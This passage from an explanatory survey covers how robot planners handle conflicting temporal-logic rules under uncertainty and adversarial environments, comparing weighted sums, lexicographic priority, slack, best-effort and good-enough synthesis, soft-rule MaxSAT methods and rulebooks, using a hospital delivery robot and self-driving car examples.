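Approval also takes time. In the tests with closed doors, Lahijanian and colleagues' robot changed its plan during the task without asking anyone. The hospital's robot could wait at the pharmacy for an answer, but while it waits, it does the same as in option A and the patient has no medicine.

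## Choosing a policy when outcomes are a matter of chance

Every plan so far has produced a single known trace. But a robot can slip, break down or find a door shut, so the same plan may obey the rules on one run and not the next. Planners usually model this with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action has a known probability of leading to each possible next state. The planner then looks for a policy instead of a fixed route. A policy specifies what the robot should do in every situation it might reach.

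Suppose another wing of the hospital has only one way from the pharmacy to the ward, a passage that runs beside a sterile zone. Only two rules apply there, G ¬s and F d. A robot that takes the passage delivers with probability 0.99. With probability 0.001 it slides into the sterile zone, where staff switch it off, and with probability 0.009 it breaks down in the passage. A robot that waits at the pharmacy never delivers and never enters the zone. The planner has to compare two distributions over sets of satisfied rules:

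| Rules satisfied | Take the passage | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.99 | 0 |
| Only G ¬s | 0.009 | 1 |
| Only F d | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.001 | 0 |

Most methods reduce each distribution to one probability per rule. Taking the passage then gives 0.999 for the sterile-zone rule and 0.99 for delivery, while waiting gives 1 and 0. These numbers don't show which violations happen together. If the robot always recovered from a slide and went on to deliver, but broke down slightly more often, both probabilities could stay the same, but in one run in a thousand the robot would go straight from the sterile zone to the ward. If the hospital minds that more than the two events separately, it needs an extra rule, such as G (s → G ¬d).

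### Adding up probabilities

The weighted approach gives each rule φᵢ a weight wᵢ and looks for a policy that maximises

Σ wᵢ · Pr(φᵢ)

Because expected values add, this sum is the expected total reward of the trace under the reward scheme of Tůmová and colleagues.

To find the best policy, the planner forms the product of the MDP and the rules' automata. It can then use value iteration, which gives each product state a provisional value, replaces it with the best expected value of any action, and repeats this until the values converge.

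Suppose the robot can also drive slowly. It then enters the sterile zone with probability only 0.0001, but its battery sometimes runs out, so it delivers with probability 0.90. If a delivery earns 1 point and entering the sterile zone costs w points, the expected scores are:

| Policy | Sterile entry | Delivery | w = 50 | w = 500 | w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
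| Drive slowly | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.85 | −0.1 |
| Drive fast | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.49 | −9.01 |

The robot drives fast if w is below 100, drives slowly if w is between 100 and 9,000, and waits if w is higher.

### Strict priority over probabilities

A hospital that ranks its rules can compare policies lexicographically, using the probability of satisfying each rule instead of the size of the violation. If the sterile-zone rule ranks highest, the robot waits, regardless of the effect on deliveries, because waiting satisfies that rule with probability 1, which is higher than 0.9999 or 0.999.

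*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the best policy one objective at a time, as the preemptive method does. After each objective, the algorithm removes every action that is not optimal for it. Removing actions would not be enough by itself when delivery ranks above the sterile-zone rule. Waiting one more step doesn't reduce the robot's chance of delivering later, so the algorithm would keep that action. The safest remaining policy under the sterile-zone rule would then be to wait at every step, and the robot would never deliver. The algorithm avoids this with an extra condition on which states the robot must eventually reach.

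The team's models can also include an opponent. In one model, a robot searches a building for a panicking person, and saving the person ranks above avoiding damage to the robot. When this model had 400,000 states, the algorithm took 548 seconds, compared with 435 seconds to solve the two objectives separately.

Strict priority's sensitivity to small differences is a particular problem here because probabilities are usually estimates. Suppose visitors occasionally push a waiting robot into the sterile zone. If the hospital estimates that risk at 0.00009, the robot waits. If it estimates 0.00011, the robot drives slowly, because driving slowly is now the safest policy. The patient's medicine therefore depends on a difference of 0.00002. Software also introduces errors. The value iteration that Chatterjee and colleagues used stops once the values change by no more than 10⁻⁸ per round, so it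 only approximates the probabilities.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which an agent needs a lexicographic ranking. The condition, called Safety First, is that a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble with no such chance. No single expected utility can represent these preferences. The paper proves that Safety First, together with standard assumptions about rational choice, leads to a utility with two components, compared lexicographically. The first depends only on the probability of safety, and the second breaks ties using the expected utility of the safe outcomes.

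### How large the weight has to be

As with step counts, a weighted sum can imitate strict priority if the weight on the top rule is large enough. Suppose the robot can only wait or drive fast. Driving fast scores 0.99 − 0.001w and waiting scores 0, so the robot waits only if

w > 0.99 / 0.001 = 990

Waiting is the better choice only if the hospital considers one entry into the sterile zone worse than 990 missed deliveries. If the chance of an entry falls to one in a million, the weight has to exceed 990,000, and at one in a billion, it has to exceed 990 million. Under strict priority, waiting is the better choice in all of these cases.

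For any one finite MDP, a large enough weight always exists. The argument for the two rules is as follows:

1. Only finitely many policies matter. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a lexicographically best policy for n goals and prohibitions needs no random choices, and needs to remember only which of them the robot has already achieved or broken. Policies of this kind are also enough for weighted sums.
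2. Among finitely many policies, there is a smallest non-zero difference g in the probability of obeying the sterile-zone rule.
3. If w is greater than 1/g, a policy that is worse on this rule loses more than 1 point. It can gain at most 1 point from deliveries, so it can't catch up.

With the slow policy included, g is 0.0001, so a weight above 10,000 is certain to work, although in this case any weight above 9,000 is enough. With more than two rules, the designer works up from the bottom of the list and makes each weight greater than the sum of all lower weights divided by g. Mixing policies at random doesn't change the result, because the score of a mixture is an average of the scores of its parts.

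But no fixed weight works for every MDP. Whatever w the hospital chooses, there could be a building where the risk is below 0.99/w, and the robot would set off there. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed, but a manufacturer that installs the same weights in a thousand hospitals has to deal with many different environments.

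The argument also fails in a single building if the robot has infinitely many policies. Suppose it can choose any speed v from 0 to 1, and at that speed it delivers with probability 0.99v and enters the sterile zone with probability 0.001v². Its score is 0.99v − 0.001wv². For any w above 495, the best speed is 495/w, which gets smaller as w grows but never reaches zero, the speed that strict priority requires.

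Strict priority may not be the right choice for the hospital. If the hospital won't accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a near-certain delivery, it can hardly use robots near a sterile zone at all. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### A ranking of traces that becomes a weighted sum

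A planner can rank traces strictly and still trade risks between rules when it compares policies. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) extends finite-trace LTL with two connectives. Ordered disjunction means "this if possible, otherwise that". Prioritised conjunction requires both parts but compares traces on the more important part first.

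Suppose the hospital combines two such preferences. The more important one is to stay out of the sterile zone or, failing that, to spend only one step there. The other is to deliver on time or, failing that, late. The language gives each trace a degree, counting from 1 for the best combination, and a dissatisfaction score equal to the degree divided by the number of acceptable combinations plus one:

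| Sterile zone | Delivery | Degree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never entered | On time | 1 | 0.2 |
| Never entered | Late | 2 | 0.4 |
| One step | On time | 3 | 0.6 |
| One step | Late | 4 | 0.8 |
| Anything else | | None | 1 |

This is a strict ranking of traces, but the planner minimises a policy's expected score, and the scores are equally spaced. A policy that always delivers late without entering the sterile zone scores 0.4. A policy that always delivers on time but has a 40 per cent chance of spending a step in the zone scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the planner chooses it. A planner that applied strict priority to the probabilities would minimise the chance of entering the zone first, and would therefore choose the late delivery.

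The spacing also depends on fallbacks that neither policy uses. If the hospital adds "return the medicine to the pharmacy" as a third choice after late delivery, there are six acceptable combinations, and one sterile step with an on-time delivery now has degree 4. The late policy scores 2/7 and the risky one 2.2/7, so the planner changes its choice.

To find the best policy, Li and colleagues translate the formula into a weighted automaton, combine it with the MDP and give a reward when the robot stops. The reward is larger for a better degree, so the policy with the highest expected reward has the lowest expected dissatisfaction.

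The experiment used an 8-by-8 grid where the robot sometimes slips sideways and can get stuck in holes. The task was to visit region b or, failing that, a or c. From most starting cells, the resulting policy had a higher chance of reaching b, and a lower chance of reaching a or c, than a policy that treated the three regions as equally good. Planning took at most 0.1 seconds.

A second test combined this preference with a less important one about visiting several regions in order. A robot starting in the upper left corner could no longer satisfy the less important preference when an extra hole blocked the way to a. Its expected reward was therefore zero, because a prioritised conjunction fails if either part fails. A designer who wants the robot to get credit for satisfying the important part alone has to add a fallback to the less important one.

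### Making progress on a task that may fail

A robot may find out only on the way that it cannot finish its task. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, give the example of a security robot that has to check every office in a building where some doors may be shut. If it can't enter one office, it should still check the rest. They use co-safe LTL, whose formulas a finite trace can satisfy regardless of what follows, and pursue three objectives in strict order:

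1. Maximise the probability of completing the task.
2. Maximise expected progress towards completing it.
3. Minimise the expected cost, such as travel time.

The order matters because the objectives conflict. If minimizing cost came first, the robot might make the task impossible as early as it could, since failing quickly can have a lower cost than succeeding.

The planner calculates progress from the formula's automaton. Accepting states have distance 0, and any other state q that can still lead to acceptance has distance

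d(q) = the minimum of d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′), over every next state q′

where n(q, q′) is the number of different combinations of facts that move the automaton from q to q′. The idea is that a move with more possible triggers should be easier to bring about. A state with no path to acceptance gets the largest distance, equal to the number of states in the automaton. When the automaton moves closer to acceptance and can't go back, the robot earns the reduction in distance as progress.

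Suppose a robot must deliver to two wards, a and b (F a ∧ F b). At the start, only the combination "a and b" completes the task immediately, so the distance is 1. After the robot delivers to ward a, either "b" or "a and b" completes the task, so the distance is 1/2. Each delivery therefore counts as half of the task.

Strict order can give a harsh result. Suppose one policy has a 10 per cent chance of reaching both wards and otherwise reaches neither, while another always reaches one ward but never the other. The first policy's expected progress is 0.1 and the second's is 0.5. The planner chooses the first because its probability of success is 0.1 rather than 0, even though neither ward gets its medicine nine times out of ten.

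A robot that can't finish could also accumulate costs forever, which would make the expected cost infinite. Lacerda and colleagues therefore remove the part of the product where no further progress is possible, and stop counting costs when the robot gets there.

The planner was tested in simulation, on a model of an office. The task was to visit three rooms without first entering a location that stood for a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and one direct connection led to the fire exit by mistake with probability 0.2. The best policy took a detour around that connection, because success has priority over saving time. If a door was shut, the simulated robot went on to the nearest room it had not yet visited.

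The policy completed the task with probability 0.729, which is the probability that all three doors are open. The expected time was 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 minutes for successful runs and 6.42 minutes for failed ones. The planner took about nine minutes to compute the policy, although the product had only 21,222 states. It spent nearly all of that time on the second and third objectives, which it optimised while holding the earlier objectives at their best values.

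*Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, by the same team of Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, describes a later version of the method that solved the same problem in about ten seconds. This version stores three values for each state, one per objective, and uses a lower-priority objective only to choose between actions that tie on all the higher-priority ones.

The progress measure works when the robot misses a goal, but not when it breaks a prohibition. The hospital's original rules would again become (¬s ∧ ¬q) U d. Entering the sterile zone or the corridor makes that formula impossible to satisfy, so routes B, C and D earn no more progress than waiting. The method also assumes that the task has some chance of success at the start, but on the hospital's original map it has none.

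### Allowing some slack

A compromise between weights and strict priority is to allow a small loss on a higher rule, as the tolerance does in the preemptive method. If p* is the best achievable probability of satisfying the top rule, the planner keeps every policy that satisfies it with probability at least p* − δ, where δ is the slack, and then applies the next rule to those policies. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2015 and, as Shakerinava and colleagues report, proved that it converges if each objective has some slack.

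In the wing with the passage, p* is 1 because the robot can wait. A slack of 0.0001 allows it to drive slowly, and a slack of 0.001 allows it to drive fast. Slack also makes the planner less sensitive to small errors in the estimates, except when a policy's risk is close to the limit. If the risk of driving fast turned out to be 0.00101, for example, a slack of 0.001 would no longer allow it.

Unlike a weight, slack allows the extra risk however small the benefit. Suppose driving fast raised the chance of delivery only from 0.90 to 0.9001. With a slack of 0.001, the robot would drive fast, even though that is ten times as risky as driving slowly. With a weight of 500, it would drive slowly. The main objection to strict priority therefore applies in reverse within the slack, because even a trivial gain in deliveries outweighs any difference in safety.

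The best policy may also involve a random choice. With a slack of 0.0005, the robot does best by driving fast with probability 4/9 and slowly otherwise. Its risk is then exactly 0.0005 and it delivers with probability 0.94, compared with 0.90 if it always drives slowly. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that optimal policies in constrained MDPs, where the planner optimises one quantity subject to fixed limits on others, may also need to randomise and may depend on where the robot starts. They prove that strict priority has neither drawback in finite discounted MDPs.

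If the building changes so that even the safest policy has a risk of 0.01, no policy meets a fixed limit of 0.001. A slack of 0.001 still leaves the planner a choice of policies, because it is added to the lowest achievable risk and so allows risks up to 0.011.

The hospital also has to decide what period the slack covers. If the risk is 0.001 per run, the chance of at least one entry into the sterile zone over a thousand independent runs is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, the hospital would have to limit the risk to about 0.00001 per run.

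### Learning without a model

All these calculations need the probabilities in advance. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that its learning algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and uses them to impose safety constraints. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues) applies the lexicographic order to ω-regular objectives, a class that includes every LTL formula. For tasks that never end, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses long-run averages instead of discounting later rewards.

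Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine learning with minimum-violation planning for a vehicle whose dynamics are unknown. They avoid learning several objectives at once, because the results are hard to control with neural networks. Instead, a planner first finds a path on the map and the vehicle then learns to follow it:

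1. The planner lets the automaton make transitions that the facts don't permit. The violation cost of a transition is the smallest number of propositions whose truth values would have to change to permit it.
2. It searches for a path with the lowest total of distance + β × violation cost, where β is much greater than 1.
3. It cuts the path into pieces wherever the automaton changes state, so that each piece has one destination.
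4. A neural network learns to drive each piece. It receives a penalty for hitting an obstacle, a large reward for reaching the destination and a small reward whenever the vehicle gets closer to it along the path than before.

The team tested this in simulation on a car and a quadrotor, with tasks that included a destination surrounded by obstacles. They also ran a test with 12 randomly placed destinations, which they repeated 50 times. The planner always found a path with minimum violation, whereas the team's earlier method returned no path when obstacles enclosed a destination.

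This method takes little account of chance when choosing a policy. The path search treats every move on the map as certain. If the task is feasible, the problem definition requires only a probability of success greater than zero, so a policy that succeeds once in a hundred runs would qualify. The weight β has the same limitation as the hospital's w, because how large it must be depends on the map. The guarantee of minimum violation applies only if each network completes its piece from any starting speed and acceleration. Training doesn't establish that, and the team suggests checking it with separate verification tools.

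## Choosing a strategy when the environment can force a violation

Sometimes nobody knows how likely a door is to be shut, and the people who shut it may react to what the robot does. The hospital then can't use an MDP, but it can treat planning as a game between the robot and its environment, meaning everything the robot doesn't control.

### The robot against the visitors

The third passage to the ward has a door that visitors can hold shut. Suppose this door is in the pharmacy wall, next to where the robot starts. Whenever visitors let it open, it stays open just long enough for a robot beside it to go through.

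At each step, the visitors either hold the door shut or let it open, and then the robot moves. A strategy for the robot gives its next move for every possible history of the door, and a strategy for the visitors gives their next action based on the robot's moves so far. Together, the two strategies produce exactly one trace. A specification is realisable if the robot has a strategy that obeys every rule, whatever strategy the visitors follow.

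With this door, the hospital's specification is satisfiable but not realisable, because the visitors can hold the door shut forever.

For a task that ends when the robot reaches a goal, software can check realisability by working backwards:

1. Start with the positions where the robot has delivered without entering the sterile zone or the corridor.
2. Add every position from which the robot has a move that leads into this set, whatever the environment does.
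3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops growing. The task is realisable if the set contains the starting position.

In the hospital, the state "beside the open door" joins the set immediately, but the robot's starting state, "beside the shut door", never does, because the visitors can always hold the door shut for another step.

For LTL in general, this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm that solves it takes worst-case time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

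If the robot has no winning strategy, ordinary synthesis returns no strategy at all. Tumova and colleagues mention two remedies that work without changing the rules, namely adding assumptions about the environment and giving the robot new skills. The methods below instead search for the best strategy available to the robot as it is.

### Best-effort strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, look for a strategy that never needlessly spoils the robot's chances. They compare strategies as follows:

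σ₁ dominates σ₂ if σ₁ achieves the goal against every environment strategy against which σ₂ achieves it

The dominance is strict if σ₁ also succeeds against some environment strategy that defeats σ₂. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

The robot's goal in the hospital is to obey all three rules. If it stays beside the door and goes through when the door opens, it succeeds against some visitors. Options A, B, C and D ignore the door and fail against every visitor, so staying beside the door strictly dominates them.

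It isn't obvious that a best-effort strategy always exists, because the robot has infinitely many strategies. For example, it could wait beside the door for ten steps and then take the corridor. Waiting eleven steps strictly dominates this, twelve strictly dominates eleven, and so on without end. In this case, waiting indefinitely dominates them all.

Every history has one of three values. It is winning if the robot can guarantee the goal from there, pending if the robot can't but could still succeed with a helpful environment, and losing if success is no longer possible. A strategy is best-effort exactly when it preserves the value of every history that can arise under it. One can always build such a strategy by having the robot follow a strategy that guarantees the goal in winning histories and a plan that would work if the environment cooperated in pending ones. In losing histories, the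 robot can do anything.

Aminof and colleagues' algorithm builds best-effort strategies by solving two games on the same product automaton, one with a hostile environment and one with a cooperative environment. They prove that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis, whereas earlier work had implied only a quadruply exponential upper bound. If the robot can guarantee the goal, every best-effort strategy guarantees it. A planner can therefore look for a best-effort strategy without first checking whether the specification is realisable.

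*Best-Effort Synthesis* also covers finite traces, where the algorithm needs only simple graph searches after building the automata. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) describes a version for planning problems. This version is much more efficient than the general method and lets a robot exploit helpful reactions from people.

### What best effort leaves undecided

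The hospital doesn't have to supply probabilities or weights, but it may get many best-effort strategies with no ranking among them. For example, it is also best-effort for the robot to pace the pharmacy and go through the door only if it is beside the door when it opens. This strategy qualifies because some visitors might open the door only for a robot that paces, and under the definition those visitors matter as much as any others. How often the door usually opens, whether every hour or once in a century, also makes no difference.

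An assumption about the environment can settle such cases. If the hospital assumes that the visitors will let the door open again and again, the robot is guaranteed to make a delivery if it stays beside the door, but not if it paces, because the door might open only when the robot is on the other side of the room.

The assumption has to limit which environment strategies count. If designers instead write it into the goal, as "if the assumption holds, then succeed", they can get a disastrous strategy. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with C-3PO, the Star Wars droid, whose captors make him load boxes. He assumes they will dismantle him if he stops while boxes remain, or if the ship has to leave before he finishes. His goal is to survive until someone rescues him. But some possible captors would punish him according to the rules if he loads a box, and break their own rules if he doesn't.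 Against them, refusing to load makes the "if" part false, so the goal counts as achieved. A strategy of refusing to load can therefore be best-effort for this goal, although it leads to certain destruction whenever the captors keep to their rules.

The best-effort criterion also doesn't rank violations. A best-effort robot waits beside the door forever if it has to, because taking the corridor would rule out obeying all three rules. If the hospital adds a deadline and the robot misses it, the history becomes losing, so every continuation is best-effort, even a long stay in the sterile zone. The hospital would need a violation measure or a second goal to choose among these continuations.

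### Good-enough strategies

*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) evaluates the robot's strategy against fixed sequences of environment inputs rather than environment strategies that react to the robot. An input sequence is hopeful if some sequence of robot moves, combined with it, would satisfy the specification. A good-enough strategy satisfies the specification on every hopeful input sequence.

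Here the input sequence lists the steps at which the door opens. If the door opens at least once, the sequence is hopeful, and a robot that always stays beside the door succeeds. The pacing robot isn't good enough, because the door might open only once, while the robot is too far away to reach it.

Every good-enough strategy is best-effort if there are no assumptions about the environment, but a good-enough strategy may not exist. Suppose the pharmacy has two such doors at opposite ends of the room. In one sequence, only the left door opens, at step 10, and in another, only the right door opens, also at step 10. Both sequences are hopeful, but they look identical until then, so the robot would have to know in advance which door will open to succeed on both. Staying beside either door is still best-effort.

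If designers write the rules in LTL, good-enough synthesis can again take doubly exponential time, because the software has to turn the rules into a deterministic automaton. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) shows that once the rules are in the form of a deterministic parity automaton, which can express any LTL rule, one can check in polynomial time whether a good-enough strategy exists, provided the number of priorities in the automaton's acceptance condition is fixed.

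For infinite traces, a good-enough strategy is one that wins the game with the goal "if the inputs make it possible to satisfy the specification, satisfy it". *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) proves that this reduction to a game fails for finite traces, and gives a separate algorithm that is orders of magnitude faster than converting the problem to ordinary LTL.

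If a good-enough robot fails, the failure was unavoidable given what the environment did. But the definition places no requirements on the robot when the input isn't hopeful, so, like best effort, it doesn't determine which rule the robot should break.

### Hard rules, soft rules and weakened versions

The hospital could make delivery compulsory and let the robot break the other two rules if necessary. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) divides rules into hard and soft in this way. The robot must satisfy the hard rules whatever the environment does. For a soft rule G φ, it gets partial credit for satisfying the weaker versions F G φ and G F φ, which are also grades in robust LTL.

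With n soft rules, the credits are as follows:

| Strongest version guaranteed | Credit for the rule | With two soft rules |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | n² + n + 1 | 7 |
| F G φ (eventually always) | n² + n | 6 |
| G F φ (infinitely often) | n² | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

In their example, a restaurant robot has to serve each of two tables one step after a request, but it can't be at both at once. If it always serves the same table, it scores 7 + 0 = 7. If it guarantees each table prompt service infinitely often, it scores 4 + 4 = 8. The weights imitate a lexicographic order that ranks strategies first by the number of rules satisfied at least infinitely often, then by the number satisfied eventually always, and then by the number satisfied in full. They point out that some applications may need the reverse order, which would favour full service at one table.

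The software searches for a controller with at most b internal states by translating the search into a weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem, which is a list of true-or-false conditions. The solver must satisfy all the hard conditions, which describe a working controller that obeys the hard rules. It then maximises the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies, which represent the versions of the soft rules. If the result isn't good enough, the software increases b and tries again. This avoids solving a separate synthesis problem for each of the 4ⁿ combinations of versions.

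The team tested this on a museum guide that must repeatedly lead visitors around two exhibitions. It must fetch a key from the staff office before entering the second. Under three soft rules, it should stay out of the office, the library and an occupied passage. The software found no controller with six states or fewer. With eight states, it found one that scored 31 out of 39 after about 16 minutes, and with ten states it ran out of time after an hour.

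A score of 31 is possible only if the robot satisfies one soft rule in full and two others only infinitely often. The robot never enters the library and always uses the passage, so it must keep returning to the office, although it needs the key only once. Dimitrova and colleagues note that better strategies exist but need larger controllers.

In a second set of tests, the software controlled small power networks. One network had three generators that could each supply one load, and any one of them could fail. After a failure, the network could supply its critical load and only one of its two ordinary loads. The best score was 8 out of 14, meaning each ordinary load was guaranteed power infinitely often but not all the time. The software found a two-state controller with this score in 0.04 seconds, then took 38 minutes to show that no controller with up to eight states could do better. On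 a network with 23 soft rules, it ran out of time at six states.

Dimitrova and colleagues also let designers rank the soft rules, but the weights they give for this case don't always reproduce the ranking. Suppose there are two rules with three versions each. The more important rule's versions have weights 1, 1 and 4, from strictest to weakest, and the other rule's versions each have weight 1. A controller that fully satisfies only the more important rule scores 6 (1 + 1 + 4), while one that satisfies only the weakest version of that rule but fully satisfies the other scores 7 (4 + 3). Giving every version of the more important rule a weight of 4 would correct this.

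### Judging a strategy by its worst case

In the hospital, if the door stays shut, the robot can guarantee a delivery only by using the sterile zone or the corridor. Taking the corridor immediately scores 7 for the sterile-zone rule and 6 for the corridor rule, a total of 13. Waiting ten steps for the door before taking the corridor also scores 13, because visitors might hold the door shut the whole time. The method therefore gives the robot no reason to try the door.

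Cao and colleagues found the same problem in their five-room example. After visiting Room 2, the robot can continue to Room 3 or go to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three rooms. From the start, both strategies guarantee a value of only 2, because on other runs the robot can visit only two rooms. Their incremental method instead maximises the guaranteed value after every history, so the robot goes to Rooms 4 and 5. On benchmarks adapted from an annual synthesis competition, this method took about as long as the original, and sometimes less.

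If the hospital values its three rules equally, a robot using the incremental method goes through the door whenever it finds the door open, because it can then guarantee all three. While the door is shut, the robot can guarantee only two, whether it waits or takes the corridor. It may therefore leave a moment before the door opens, while a best-effort robot would stay.

### Finding every set of rules the robot can guarantee

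The hospital might want to see what the robot can guarantee before deciding how much each rule is worth. Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Property Synthesis*, describe an algorithm that finds every set of finite-trace rules the robot can guarantee together. It works backwards like the algorithm for a single task, but each entry is a pair of a position and a set of rules:

1. Start with every pair in which the position already satisfies all the rules in the set.
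2. Add a pair if the robot has a move from that position after which it can still guarantee the same set, whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat until no new pairs appear.

The number of sets can be exponential, so the software uses a single Boolean formula to represent many of them instead of listing each one. This works because a robot that can guarantee a set of rules can also guarantee every subset of it. In the team's tests, this approach was up to a hundred times faster than solving a separate problem for each set.

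For the hospital, the algorithm would find three largest sets of requirements: delivery and the sterile-zone rule, delivery and the corridor rule, and both rules without delivery. It would also provide a strategy for each set, but the hospital has to say which set it prefers.

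## Rules that are not ranked against each other

The hospital's managers may be unable to say which of these sets they prefer. Suppose they agree that delivering the medicine matters most but disagree on whether the sterile-zone rule or the corridor rule comes next. They can leave those two unranked, and a planner can still discard the options that are clearly worse.

As with options, designers may leave two rules unranked because they lack information or a common standard of comparison. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) mentions a robot that has lost contact with its server. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. A full ranking can also take too much work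 to collect, since 200 rules make 19,900 pairs to compare. The people in charge may also disagree. For example, the infection-control team might rank the sterile zone second, while the night nurses rank the corridor second.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. A rulebook consists of a finite set of rules, each with its own violation measure, and a preorder that ranks some rules above others. It compares two traces x and y as follows:

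x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule r′ that x violates less than y does

In other words, only a better score on a higher rule can excuse a worse score on a lower one.

Suppose the hospital ranks delivery above the other two rules and leaves those two unranked against each other. The short corridor route (C) beats the long one (D) because it spends fewer steps in the corridor and ties on everything else. The sterile route (B) is worse than C on the sterile-zone rule but better on the corridor rule. A better score can make up for a worse one only if it is on a higher-ranked rule, and neither of these rules ranks higher, so B and C are incomparable. B and D are incomparable for the same reason. Waiting (A) is worst because it is the only option that doesn't deliver, and delivery outranks anything the other options do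 in the sterile zone or the corridor.

If no two rules have equal rank, x is at least as good as y exactly when x is at least as good under every complete ranking of the rules that fits the rulebook. If each of x's worse scores has an excuse, the first rule on which x and y differ favours x in every such ranking. If x's worse score on some rule r has no excuse, y wins under a ranking that lists the rules above r first, and then r.

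Two complete rankings fit the hospital's rulebook. From best to worst, the order is C, D, B, A if the sterile zone ranks second, and B, C, D, A if the corridor does. Both rankings place C above D and A last, and they differ only in where B falls. The infection-control team and the night nurses can therefore use the rulebook to record what they agree on.

This also explains why a rulebook can't produce a cycle like the one among routes P, Q and R. Each complete ranking is transitive, so the comparisons common to all of them are transitive too. Censi and colleagues prove transitivity for all rulebooks, including those with rules of equal rank.

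Giving the sterile-zone and corridor rules equal rank would not by itself change the hospital's result. Neither rule could excuse a violation of the other, so B and C would still be incomparable. The difference from leaving them unranked is that designers may merge rules of equal rank into one, for example with a weighted sum. With the earlier weights of 5 for a sterile step and 2 for a corridor step, B scores 5 and C scores 8, so B becomes the best option.

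### Who completes the ranking

Censi and colleagues let designers change a rulebook by merging rules of equal rank, adding a priority between two unranked rules, or adding a new rule below all the others. None of these changes reverses an existing strict preference. A regulator could therefore publish a rulebook with the most important priorities, and manufacturers could add to it without reversing those priorities.

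In one example, a car meets an obstacle and can stop, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first but does not rank lane keeping and clearance against each other, so squeezing past and crossing the boundary are incomparable. In tests with nuTonomy's research planner, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping was ranked above clearance, and crossed the boundary when the order was reversed.

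In another test, the ranking determined which of two vehicles the car hit. The vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to brake and so hit the vehicle at a lower speed. When the planner gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. The second ranking reduces the car's liability but makes the impact faster. Censi and colleagues argue that regulations should set priorities about safety and liability after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers alone.

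Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare cases, such as "do not scare farm animals".

There is less evidence on whether rulebooks match people's judgements of good driving. Halder and colleagues cite *The Reasonable Crowd*, a 2021 study by Helou and colleagues, for the claim that rulebooks are easier to interpret than machine-learning models. But people may understand why a rulebook ranks one manoeuvre above another and still disagree with the ranking.

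### Rulebooks with uncertain outcomes

A standard rulebook compares outcomes after they have happened. Wongpiromsarn extends the method to planning by replacing each rule's violation with

max(ρ − γ, 0)

where ρ is the risk of violating the rule and γ is a threshold below which the risk doesn't count. Designers can measure risk by the expected violation, the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases, and can choose differently for each rule.

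In the hospital wing with a single passage, the robot enters the sterile zone with probability 0.001 if it drives fast and 0.0001 if it drives slowly. It fails to deliver with probability 0.01 or 0.10 respectively. Suppose the hospital leaves the two rules unranked, uses expected violations, and sets a threshold of 0.0005 for the sterile zone and zero for delivery:

| Policy | Sterile zone, above threshold | Missed delivery |
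|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Drive slowly | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |

Driving slowly is better than waiting, and driving fast is incomparable with both. If the hospital then ranks the sterile-zone rule first, the robot drives slowly, but it would wait if there were no threshold.

The measure of risk affects which option is eliminated. Using the expected violation eliminates waiting. If the hospital instead uses the worst case for the sterile zone, driving fast and driving slowly tie on that rule, since the robot might enter the zone either way. Driving slowly is then eliminated because driving fast delivers more often, and waiting is incomparable with both.

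### An automaton for preferences

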